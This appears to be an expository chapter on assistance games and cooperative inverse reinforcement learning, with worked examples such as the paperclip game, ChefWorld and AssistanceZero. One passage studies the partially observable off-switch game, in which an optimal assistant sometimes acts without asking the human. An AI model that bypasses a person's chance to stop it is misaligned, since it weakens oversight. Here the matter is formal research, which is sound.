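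The prior also matters surprisingly little. Her cutoffs don't depend on it, because she knows θ. After an even demonstration, any prior that rules nothing out gives a mean between 0.446 and 0.554, which is within the range where the even batch is best (0.444 to 0.556). After two staples, the robot would switch away from staples only if nearly all of the prior's weight below the first cutoff lay in the narrow range between 4/9 and 41/92. On the lawn, by contrast, a modest change in the literal robot's prior was enough to make it cross forbidden grass.

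The robot can learn from an even demonstration only because the woman would have made something else if θ had been different. People interpret ordinary language in the same way, by considering what a speaker could have said but didn't. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a woman, Harriet, who stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch a cup of coffee. The station has none. If Robbie treats the order as a goal to achieve no matter what, he travels to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later. But Harriet would not have given the order unless she believed that she could get coffee nearby at a sensible price. Robbie should infer that belief from the order and, when it turns out to be false, report back.

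Russell argues that scripts written in advance could cover only a few common cases, and that flexible behaviour has to come from interactions that are in effect solutions of an assistance game. He doesn't calculate an equilibrium for the coffee order, which would require a list of everything Harriet might have said and when she would have said it. That list would be far harder to write down than the three options in the paperclip game.

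### What the equilibrium is worth

At θ = 0.49 the woman gained about 4. To find the average gain, we have to include all the values of θ for which nothing changed.

With expert demonstration and a literal robot, the total is 92(1 − θ) below 1/2 and 92θ above it. The two halves are mirror images, so the average is twice the integral over the lower half:

2 × 92 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 69.00

In equilibrium, the formula for the lower part stops at 41/92, and a middle stretch of width 10/92 earns 51:

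2 × 92 × (41/92 − ½ × (41/92)²) + 51 × 10/92 = 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

Finally, suppose that the robot could read θ directly. She would make whatever she liked best, for an average of 1.5. The robot would make 90 staples below 4/9, 90 paperclips above 5/9 and the even batch in between:

1.5 + 2 × 90 × (4/9 − ½ × (4/9)²) + 50 × 1/9 = 1.5 + 62.22 + 5.56 = 69.28

A fourth case for comparison is a robot that ignores her. It would act on the prior mean of 1/2 and always make the even batch.

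| | Her items | The robot's batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores what she does | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.50 |
| Expert demonstration, literal robot | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| Equilibrium | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Robot knows θ | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

The equilibrium recovers almost all of what the robot lost by not knowing θ, while the human gives up about 0.006 by making items she would rather have made differently. The robot's loss was small, because watching an expert was already worth 17.5 more than not watching at all. The equilibrium adds another 0.27, which raises the total by about 0.4%.

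Telling the robot more about θ would not necessarily help her. Suppose she divided the range of θ into equal thirds and made two staples in the lowest third, one of each in the middle and two paperclips in the highest. With three signals and a uniform prior, no other rule leaves the robot with a smaller average squared error about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this rule to illustrate Theorem 2, because the robot would respond to two staples by acting as though θ were 1/6. Yet the total falls to 68.11, less than an expert achieves. At θ = 0.35, for instance, she would get 51 of each, although 92 staples would be worth 59.8 to her.

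The robot only needs to know θ accurately enough to choose the best of three batches. In equilibrium, the human's cutoffs fall almost exactly where the best batch changes.

### When the gain is larger

The gain is small here because an expert demonstration already reveals which side of 1/2 θ is on. That is all the robot needs for about nine values of θ in ten. The equilibrium changes the outcome only between the cutoffs, where the gain is largest next to 1/2. There she gets 51 instead of 46. The gain falls in a straight line to zero at each cutoff, so its average over all values of θ is the area of a triangle with height 5 and base 10/92:

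½ × 5 × 10/92 = 25/92 ≈ 0.27

A better even batch makes this triangle taller and wider. Suppose the robot could make 65 of each instead of 50. Her even total would rise from 51 to 66, giving the triangle a height of 66 − 46 = 20 and a base of 40/92. The average gain would rise sixteenfold to 4.35, and she would give an even demonstration for any θ between about 0.28 and 0.72. The expert and the literal robot would still average 69.00, since they almost never use the even batch.

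If the even batch were worth more than 67.5, the literal robot would make that batch no matter what an expert did. If she made two staples, the robot would still infer only that θ averages 1/4, and so would value 90 staples at 67.5.

More generally, teaching helps when an expert's behaviour leaves out something the robot will need later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated people in a grid world. In the first half of each game, the person steers the robot while it observes. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward for a square depends on how close it is to several landmarks, and θ lists the weights on those landmarks, some positive and some negative. An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. If it later starts on the other side of the map, it can't tell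 which nearby squares have high rewards.

The alternative demonstrator knows that the robot is running an IRL algorithm. She chooses a path τ by the rule

maximise φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) records how much of each landmark's influence the path picks up, and φ(τ)·θ is the reward she earns along the way. The target φ_θ is the record that the robot would expect, on average, from a person with her θ. The number η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to come close to it. In the example that the paper illustrates, her path visits both of the high-reward areas instead of parking in one.

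The results in the thesis are average regret over 500 random choices of θ. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value.

| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 landmarks | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Instructive demonstration removes nearly all of the loss with three landmarks but only about three-quarters with ten, presumably because a single path gives less information about ten weights than about three.

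These figures are not comparable with the paperclip totals, because they leave out any reward the demonstrator gave up while teaching. They also come from one round of adjustment, not an equilibrium, because the demonstrator adapts to the robot's algorithm while the robot still assumes she is an expert. The simulated demonstrator responds to the robot's exact algorithm, which few owners of household robots would know. The experiment supports the claim that a good demonstration for an IRL robot can differ greatly from an expert one, but it does not test whether people would find such demonstrations unaided.

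A second experiment varied how rational the robot took the demonstrator to be. Her instructive demonstrations worked best at an intermediate setting. If the robot assumed she acted at random, it learned nothing from her path. If it assumed she was perfectly rational, many values of θ predicted the same path, so she could not show the robot which one was hers.

### What follows for inverse reinforcement learning

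The paperclip game proves Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper. Write E for the strategy of expert demonstration and br(·) for the best response to a strategy. IRL followed by acting on the mean is the robot's best response to an expert, so it is br(E). The theorem states that in some apprenticeship games

br(br(E)) ≠ E

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert. But if the robot uses IRL, the human's best strategy may be to stop acting as an expert. In that case, expert demonstration and IRL are not an equilibrium.

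The theorem shows only that such games exist. If the robot could not make the even batch and had to choose between 90 staples and 90 paperclips, it would need to know only whether θ is above or below 1/2. The human's expert demonstration already conveys that without reducing her immediate reward, so it is her best response and the pair of strategies is stable. IRL's assumption of expert demonstration is therefore safe in some tasks and unsafe in others that look much the same. Here the difference is the robot's list of options, which a designer might extend without considering the inference algorithm.

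A designer who tests IRL on people working alone might not notice the problem, because people may behave like experts until they have seen how the robot responds. Once they have, about 11% of demonstrations in the paperclip game would become even ones, which should almost never happen under the expert model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite the investigation of accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

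Most of the IRL method still applies, because a pragmatic robot can use the same Bayesian update with a different P(action | θ). In the paperclip game, the designer would replace the single cutoff at 1/2 with two cutoffs, at 41/92 and 51/92.

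## Longer games: planning over what the robot believes

Each player moves only once in the paperclip game, so the robot has only 27 rules to choose from and we can try them all. If the woman made two pairs of items before the robot chose its batch, the robot would need a reply to each of nine sequences, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 rules. With three pairs there would be 3²⁷, more than seven trillion. Cooking a meal together takes more moves than that, and the robot acts while it is still learning.

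Most of those rules differ only in ways that don't matter. The robot should reply the same way to any two sequences that leave it with the same belief about θ and the world in the same state. The methods for longer games therefore plan over beliefs instead of histories.

### A coordinator who sees what both players see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a construction that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. An imaginary coordinator sees the state of the world and everything the two players do, but not θ. In each round he gives the robot an action and gives the woman a rule that lists one action for every value of θ. She then takes the action listed for her own θ.

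The players don't need a real coordinator, because his instructions depend only on things both players can see, so each can work them out alone. They also lose nothing by following him, because his instructions can reproduce any pair of strategies. Once the history so far is fixed, the woman's strategy is a rule from θ to actions and the robot's is a single action, and the coordinator could have issued exactly those instructions.

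The game now has a single decision-maker, who doesn't know θ. By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which one agent acts repeatedly in a world whose state it can't fully see. The hidden state here combines the state of the world with θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. The coordinator sees what the robot sees, so he has the same belief as the robot, and he can act optimally knowing only that belief and the current state. So there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the robot's belief, the current state, and, for the woman, her knowledge of θ.

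The lawn example is small enough to solve by hand. The robot with the parcel again has a belief of 1/2 and the same payoffs (1 or −1 for crossing, 0 for going round). We also assume that walking on forbidden grass lowers the woman's payoff by 1. With two values of θ and two routes, the coordinator has four rules to consider.

| If the grass is fine | If it is off limits | What the robot learns | Expected total |
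|---|---|---|---|
| grass | pavement | everything | 1/2 |
| pavement | pavement | nothing | 0 |
| grass | grass | nothing | −1/2 |
| pavement | grass | everything | 0 |

He picks the top row, in which she walks on the grass to show that it is fine. He never has to guess P(action | θ), because he chose the rule that determines it. When he sees her on the pavement, he eliminates every value of θ for which the rule would have put her on the grass.

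In a longer game, the total also includes whatever the pair can earn later with the belief they end up with. Write V(s, b) for the most they can expect from state s when the robot's belief is b. Then

V(s, b) = max over δ and a_R of E[ R(s, δ(θ), a_R; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

where δ is the woman's rule, a_R is the robot's action, and s′ and b′ are the state and belief that follow. An equation of this form, which gives the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations after it, is a Bellman equation. A computer can solve it by starting at the last round, where there is no future, and working backwards.

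### What the rules cost

The weakness of the coordinator approach is the number of possible rules δ. If the human has three actions and θ has ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from in every round. If the robot also has three actions, there are 177,147 combinations of a rule and a robot action, and each further value of θ triples that number. In general, there are |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| combinations.

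The reduction to a POMDP is still an improvement. Without it, an assistance game is a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents act on separate information. Such problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. They are hard mostly because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen so far. In an assistance game the woman's only secret is θ, which she learns at the start, so her private information does not grow. Fisac and colleagues add that POMDPs are themselves PSPACE-complete, and no known method for PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as the problems get bigger.

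The coordinator also needs a woman who follows his rule without fail, and a real one makes mistakes.

### A recursion with a fixed point in every step

Fisac and colleagues replace the perfectly rational woman with a noisily rational one. In each turn the robot moves first, and she acts after seeing its move, or enough of the start of it to predict the rest. Their model has four parts, all built on one quantity, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ). This is the total reward the pair can expect if her preference parameter is θ, the state is s, the robot's belief is b, and she now takes action a_H while the robot takes a_R.

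Her choice rule is the usual exponential formula:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, Q also depends on the robot's belief b, which makes the human more likely to take an action that leaves the robot with a better belief.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her choice rule as the likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

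It doesn't know θ, so it picks the action with the highest Q on average, over its belief about θ and over what she may do in reply:

r(s, b) = the a_R that maximises Σ b(θ) P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

where the sum runs over θ and a_H. Finally, a Bellman equation gives Q itself:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[ Q(s′, b′, a_H′, r(s′, b′); θ) ]

Here a_H′ is her next action, which she draws from the same choice rule.

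In an ordinary POMDP, the designer specifies in advance how likely each observation is in each hidden state, so the planner can compute b′ before computing any values. In this model, b′ depends on her choice rule, her choice rule depends on Q, and Q depends on b′. Working backwards from the last round settles all the later values, but the circularity of watching and being watched remains within each step.

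The lawn example shows what solving one of these steps involves. Take β = 2 and γ = 1, and let the robot stand still while she walks. On the last move, the robot crosses if it thinks the grass is more likely than not to be fine. Her Q for the earlier move depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, so we guess that it will cross if she took the grass and go round if she took the pavement.

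| | Q of grass | Q of pavement | She takes the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is fine | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Grass is off limits | −2 | 0 | 2% |

With these probabilities, the robot's belief that the grass is fine rises to 98% if she walks on it and falls to 11% if she doesn't. So it does cross in one case and go round in the other, and the guess was right. A literal robot with the same β would reach only 81% and 36%. (The opposite guess, in which the robot crosses after seeing her on the pavement, also passes the test, so the fixed point need not be unique.)

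### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tried the recursion in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. A person wants either soup or salad and cannot or will not say which. The ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, with no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Either player can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person can't make either dish alone. The pair earns a reward only if it makes the dish the person wants.

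In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but gets the dish wrong, because it assumes that she acts as though it already knew the recipe. Presumably, a person who wanted salad and acted that way might well leave the spinach to the robot.

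With four recipes and a robot that begins with no idea which she wants, the pair succeeds this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert person, literal robot | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A pedagogic person who makes a fair number of mistakes (β = 2.5) does about as well as an expert who makes none. At β = 1, neither the pedagogic nor the expert pair does well. Even when choosing between certain success and certain failure, a person at β = 1 picks success only 73% of the time, compared with 99% at β = 5, and the game lasts several turns.

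The gap at β = 5 is large, but in both rows the robot cooks with exactly the kind of simulated person it expects. The experiment measures how much an equilibrium is worth once the players are in it. It doesn't test how a pragmatic robot does with an expert, or how either robot does with a real cook.

### Searching the robot's plans instead of the woman's rules

The food in ChefWorld can be in only 18 states. Planning for larger problems required avoiding a search through all 59,049 rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most of that search is unnecessary.

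Their method starts from the robot's plan. A conditional plan σ consists of an action to take now and, for each thing the woman might do, another plan to follow next. Once σ is fixed, she has no uncertainty left about the robot. She knows θ too, so her best action is a matter of arithmetic: look at where the plan leads after each of her actions and take the best. If α_σ(s, θ) is the value of plan σ in state s to a woman with preference parameter θ, and σ(a_H) is the plan that follows her action a_H, then

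α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over a_H of E[ α_σ(a_H)(s′, θ) ]

With three actions and ten values of θ, this means computing 30 numbers for each plan, whereas the coordinator had to compare 59,049 rules. The answer is still optimal because the method discards only rules that are not her best response to the plan. The same shortcut worked in the paperclip game, where it was enough to check the robot's 27 rules instead of her infinitely many rules.

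The small circularity within each step also disappears, because the plan lists replies to her actions, not to beliefs. She doesn't have to choose perfectly, since replacing the maximum with an average weighted by the probability of each action allows for noisily rational choice, or any other model in which her choice depends only on how good each action is.

Malik and colleagues timed the standard method against theirs on a cooking game with two ingredients.

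| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. The standard method ran for two hours without finishing, and the modified method took five seconds. The slowdown is as expected, because the robot's plan needs a reply to each of her actions, and the number of possible plans is exponential in the number of those actions. The modified update removes the exponent that came from θ but not the one that comes from her actions.

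They could then study solutions to larger games. In one of them, a woman wants either a sandwich, made from bread and meat, or a tomato soup. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes first, because the sandwich doesn't need them. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but the robot knows that she would have reached for the tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld because the ingredient she passed up there was a different one.

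*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well efficient algorithms can do in the general case. It studies a game that repeats many times. In each round the person sees θ, which may change between rounds, and acts, and then the assistant replies. The benchmark is the best pair of fixed rules, one that picks the person's action from θ and one that picks the assistant's reply from the person's action. With ten values of θ and three actions for each player, there are 59,049 × 27 pairs of rules, or about 1.6 million. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

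The 63% comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's rule is like a list of services, one for each action the person can take. For any θ, she uses whichever entry suits her best. A new entry helps only for values of θ that the existing entries serve badly, so each one tends to add less than the last, and mathematicians know good approximate methods for such problems. The limit applies to the worst case over all possible games, so a particular kitchen may be much easier, but a general method that is both fast and exact is unlikely.

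### Ten to the power of four hundred goals

What people want is far more complicated than six recipes, and the obvious objection to assistance games is that they will never scale much beyond that. A robot cannot keep an explicit probability for every possible θ when θ describes something as complicated as a house, and it would have to learn what the person wants and how to work with her at the same time. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings on such grounds.

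They replied with an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. θ is the finished house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20. Each correct block adds 1 to the pair's reward, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

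Laidlaw and colleagues first kept a simulated person's behavior fixed and trained an assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The simulated person finished 70.8% of the house alone and 71.6% with this assistant.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which actions are promising, how well things are likely to go from here, what the finished house should look like, and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. This extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a network with search. Unlike AlphaZero, which could work out the result of a move from the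 rules of the game, AssistanceZero has to predict both the person's actions and the score.

For each of the 1,100 positions, the network gives the probability of each of ten types of block, so it outputs 11,000 numbers rather than 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities. Since the reward is a sum over blocks, these are enough to calculate the average value of placing a particular block, much as the mean of θ was enough for the paperclip robot. But they leave out relationships between blocks, such as a window on the left making a window on the right more likely, so the network has to pick up such patterns by making a new prediction after every move.

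With the same simulated person, the pair now completed 79.8% of the house. The assistant built 27% of it, and the person needed 158 block actions, compared with 200 when she worked alone.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the human's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and it removed the rest of the excess.

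### Does the simulated person teach?

AssistanceZero computes only half of an equilibrium, the assistant's best response to a person whose behaviour stays fixed. That response depends a good deal on how Laidlaw and colleagues modelled the person.

They compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real ones. The simulated people trained only to maximise reward predicted real players' actions badly. One of these, which approximates noisily rational choice, had finished 96% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for the real players. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when paired with the other simulated people, which casts some doubt on the exponential formula at the centre of the ChefWorld recursion. They chose piKL, which adds some planning to a network that imitates the recordings. It had finished 44% after five minutes.

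When piKL plans, however, it assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it can't choose a block in order to inform the assistant. It may have picked up some habits of showing a helper what to build through imitation, because half of the recordings show people building with a human helper who hadn't seen the plan. piKL would break a misplaced block just to fix the house, and the assistant can still learn a lot from that.

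The formal model restricts her further by letting her actions depend only on the state and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form, but the result there also lets her strategy depend on the robot's belief, and sometimes it must. Suppose she has two buttons and two presses to tell a robot which of four dishes she wants, and nothing in the state records the first press. The first press can narrow four dishes to two. To separate the remaining two, she has to use a different rule the second time, although the state looks the same. In Minecraft this probably matters less, since every block changes the state. (The networks that imitate real players do take the history into account.)

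AssistanceZero therefore answers the part of the objection about size, since the assistant inferred a goal and acted on it despite an enormous Θ. The part about two players adapting to each other is still open, because the simulated person never adapts and the real people had only one house in which to get used to the assistant. A year later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still regard planning over beliefs as too slow for a robot that has to respond immediately, so they instead use a single round of best responses in a special class of games.

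### When the robot has secrets too

All the reductions so far assume that the robot has no private information. If the robot has private information, the coordinator can't share the robot's belief, and the woman can't compute it. But a robot may well have seen inside a cupboard that she hasn't opened, or read a file that she hasn't.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world. Each player's strategy then depends on their own history of observations and actions. A coordinator would have to give the robot a rule as well as the human, with an action for each sequence of observations the robot might have made, and the number of possible sequences grows every round. These games are as hard as general two-player decentralised POMDPs, so Theorem 1 no longer makes the problem easier to solve.

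The robot's behaviour can change too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example with a single decision. A woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a piece of code, which is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, drop it, or ask her for permission. Dropping the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

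| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. She can't tell what kind of code it is, so she has to average over the two kinds. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Refusing is worth 0, so the pair averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

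The best pair of strategies averages 7/4. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is now the right choice in both cases and worth 5/2 on average. A request for permission now signals that the code is modern, so she and the assistant are each interpreting the other's actions. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2.

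Even though the two share the same payoff and she makes no mistakes, the assistant does best by sometimes acting without giving her the chance to stop it. This could not happen with a rational person in an earlier version of the game, by Hadfield-Menell and others in 2017, because she knew everything the assistant knew. Garber and colleagues generalize that result by proving that if the assistant's observations add nothing to hers, some optimal pair of strategies has it always ask. They also prove that some optimal pair has it never ask if her observations add nothing to the assistant's.

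Between those extremes, better information for either player never lowers the best payoff that the two can reach together. But it can make the assistant ask less often, even when the person is the one who learns more. A designer who gives users more information in the hope that the assistant will consult them more may therefore get the opposite result.

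## Reaching an equilibrium by rounds of best response

Planning over beliefs solves for both players' strategies at once, and the computation grows quickly with the number of goals and actions. Iterated best response needs less computation and updates one player's strategy at a time. It starts with a woman who ignores the robot and finds the robot's best response to her. It then finds her best response to that robot, then the robot's best response to her new strategy, and so on. If a full round leaves both strategies unchanged, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention iterated best response as one of the approximate methods that their Theorem 1 justifies, since the players need to track only the state and the robot's belief.

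In a common-payoff game, a round can't lower the payoff. A player who switches to a better reply raises the payoff for both, and with finitely many strategies it can't keep rising forever. If the players switch only when they gain, they must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium. Milli and Dragan point out that the woman doesn't have to be perfectly rational for the payoff to keep rising, as long as her new strategy does at least as well as her old one against the robot she now faces.

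Without a common payoff, the rounds may never settle. If the child expects the present in the left cupboard, the woman puts it in the right one. The child then opens the right one, so the woman goes back to the left one.

The equilibrium that the rounds reach depends on the players' starting strategies. In the grocery game, two players who begin on the porch will stay there. The paperclip game began with expert demonstration and reached the best equilibrium after one round.

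### The lawn, round by round

On the lawn, the pedagogic woman always walked on the grass when it was fine, so after one round a walk on the pavement took the robot's belief that the grass was fine from 1/3 to 0. Hers was a strict best response, in which the slightest advantage decides the choice. Milli and Dragan think it unrealistic to expect people always to find the single most informative demonstration. Cooperative inference, the model of teaching that Yang and Shafto's group developed, uses a softer rule. With equal priors, its two equations are:

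P_robot(θ | route) ∝ P_woman(route | θ)

P_woman(route | θ) ∝ P_robot(θ | route)

The first is Bayes' rule. In the second, she chooses each route with probability proportional to how strongly it would make the robot believe the truth.

The woman in the earlier example starts by taking the pavement half the time if the grass is fine and always if it is off limits. When the grass is fine, seeing her on the pavement would leave the literal robot with a belief of 1/3 in the truth, and seeing her on the grass would leave it with a belief of 1. She chooses between pavement and grass in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so she now takes the pavement a quarter of the time. When the robot sees her there, its belief that the grass is fine becomes (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5. In the next round she chooses in the ratio 1/5 to 1, and the belief falls to 1/7.

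| Round | She takes the pavement when the grass is fine | Belief that the grass is fine, after the pavement | Average belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 86% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 89% |
| 49 | 1/100 | 1/101 | 99% |

If the belief is x in one round, it is x/(1 + 2x) in the next. Equivalently, 1/x goes up by 2 each round (3, 5, 7, 9). The belief approaches 0 slowly and never reaches it.

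The starting guess about her makes little difference. If she began by taking the pavement nine times out of ten when the grass was fine, the beliefs would be 9/19, 9/37 and 9/55, and they would still go to 0.

### Why the replies settle

We can put the numbers in a table with a row for each route and a column for each value of θ. The robot's step divides every row by its total, and the woman's step divides every column by its total. Yang and colleagues identified this procedure as the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, or Sinkhorn scaling, which Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967 as a way to adjust a table until all its rows and columns sum to one.

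Their proof that it converges is short enough to follow in the lawn example. It uses the product of two entries, the one for pavement and "off limits" and the one for grass and "fine". As the players take turns, this product goes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, and it can never fall. After the robot's step, each row sums to one, so the column totals average one, and positive numbers that average one have a product of at most one. The woman's step divides our product by the product of the column totals. Dividing by a number no greater than one can't reduce it. The same argument covers the robot's step. Since our product never falls and can't exceed one, it must converge.

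This proof needs a square table with at least one way to pair every route with a different meaning using only positive entries. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* extends convergence to tables with any number of rows and columns, as long as no row or column is all zeros. In a square table, an entry shrinks to zero if no such pairing uses it. On the lawn, pairing the pavement with "fine" would leave the grass to mean "off limits", and that entry is zero because she never walks on forbidden grass. The rounds are so slow because they start with the entry for pavement and "fine" still in the table. Deleting it at the start gives the same limit in a single step.

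Even a rare slip changes the result. Suppose she strays onto forbidden grass once in a hundred walks. Both pairings are now possible, and dividing rows and columns doesn't change the ratio between their products, which is (0.99 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 99. Only one table has this ratio and has rows and columns that all sum to one. In that table, the belief after a walk on the pavement is about 9%, so it settles there however many rounds the players go through. The same paper proves that small enough changes to the starting table always have small effects on the limit. But the effect can be several times larger than the change, as it is here.

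The rounds can also settle without improving communication much. If the person who presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object starts by pressing the matching button 60% of the time, the rounds leave her at 60%, because the rows and columns of the table already sum to one. If she starts at 50%, the buttons never indicate which object she wants. Yang and colleagues prove that, for square tables, communication becomes perfect only when exactly one pairing is possible.

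She does better if she favours the more informative action more strongly. If she chooses in proportion to the square of the robot's belief, the lawn beliefs go 1/3, 1/11, 1/123, and her 60% rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Rational Speech Act models, which linguists use for speakers and listeners, have the same recursion with an adjustable exponent α. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) shows that their rounds never lower a combined score of expected utility and the randomness of the speaker's choices, weighted by α, but need not maximise expected utility itself. For the two buttons, utility is the logarithm of the listener's belief in the truth. At α = 1, a clearer code gains exactly as much utility as it loses in randomness, so she stays at 60%.

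*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) connects the rounds to optimal transport, the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. The teacher moves probability from meanings to examples, and a move takes more effort the less the learner would believe the meaning after seeing the example. This also works for unequal priors, because the rows and columns can be scaled to match the priors instead of to sum to one.

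Wang and colleagues also sort earlier models by how many rounds they compute. Some teaching models continue until the replies stop changing. They count the 2016 assistance-game model among those that stop after one or two steps. They argue that stopping early is often far from optimal and makes the result more sensitive to a wrong guess about the other player.

### The first round in a grid world

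The 2016 navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person steers a robot past landmarks before it steers itself, is a single reply of this kind. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a noisily rational person and looks for weights under which she would, on average, pick up as much of each landmark's influence as the real demonstrator did. The teaching demonstrator therefore tried to match the average that the robot expected.

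For each of the 500 sets of weights, they measured regret, how closely the robot's estimated rewards matched the true ones, and how closely the paths predicted by the estimated rewards matched those predicted by the true ones. The three measures agreed poorly, so they tested each separately. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three. Its lead on the two measures other than regret was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, which they take as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach.

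The tea-and-coffee kitchen shows why teaching worked best on a robot that expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. Suppose one woman prefers coffee by 1 unit and another by 3, and the robot watches each for ten mornings. If it assumes β = 1, it expects about seven coffees from the first woman and nine or ten from the second. The first can then show that her preference is mild by making tea three times, giving up 3 units. If the robot assumes that people choose at random, it expects five coffees from both. If it assumes that they always choose the drink they prefer, it expects ten from both, and seven coffees fit neither. The robot expects different behaviour from the two women only when it assumes some noise but not pure chance, so only then can the first woman show how strong her preference is by how often she makes coffee.

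In a full round, the robot would next learn to expect paths chosen to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work the question of how two independent players might then reach strategies that are best responses to each other.

### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add the robot's reply, which makes four levels in all.

| Level | What the player assumes | How the player chooses |
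|---|---|---|
| H0, the expert | she is working alone | noisily, by what each action is worth to her |
| R1, the literal robot | the person is H0 | updates its belief, then chooses noisily by expected value |
| H2, the pedagogic person | the robot is R1 | by what she and R1 can expect to earn |
| R3, the pragmatic robot | the person is H2 | updates its belief, then takes the best action |

Only R3 runs on a real robot, and the other three are steps in its calculation. To shorten that calculation, R1, H2 and R3 all estimate future value as if the robot will know the goal from the next move on. Planners use the same shortcut, called QMDP, for a single agent under uncertainty. It is usually too optimistic because most uncertainty lasts longer than one move.

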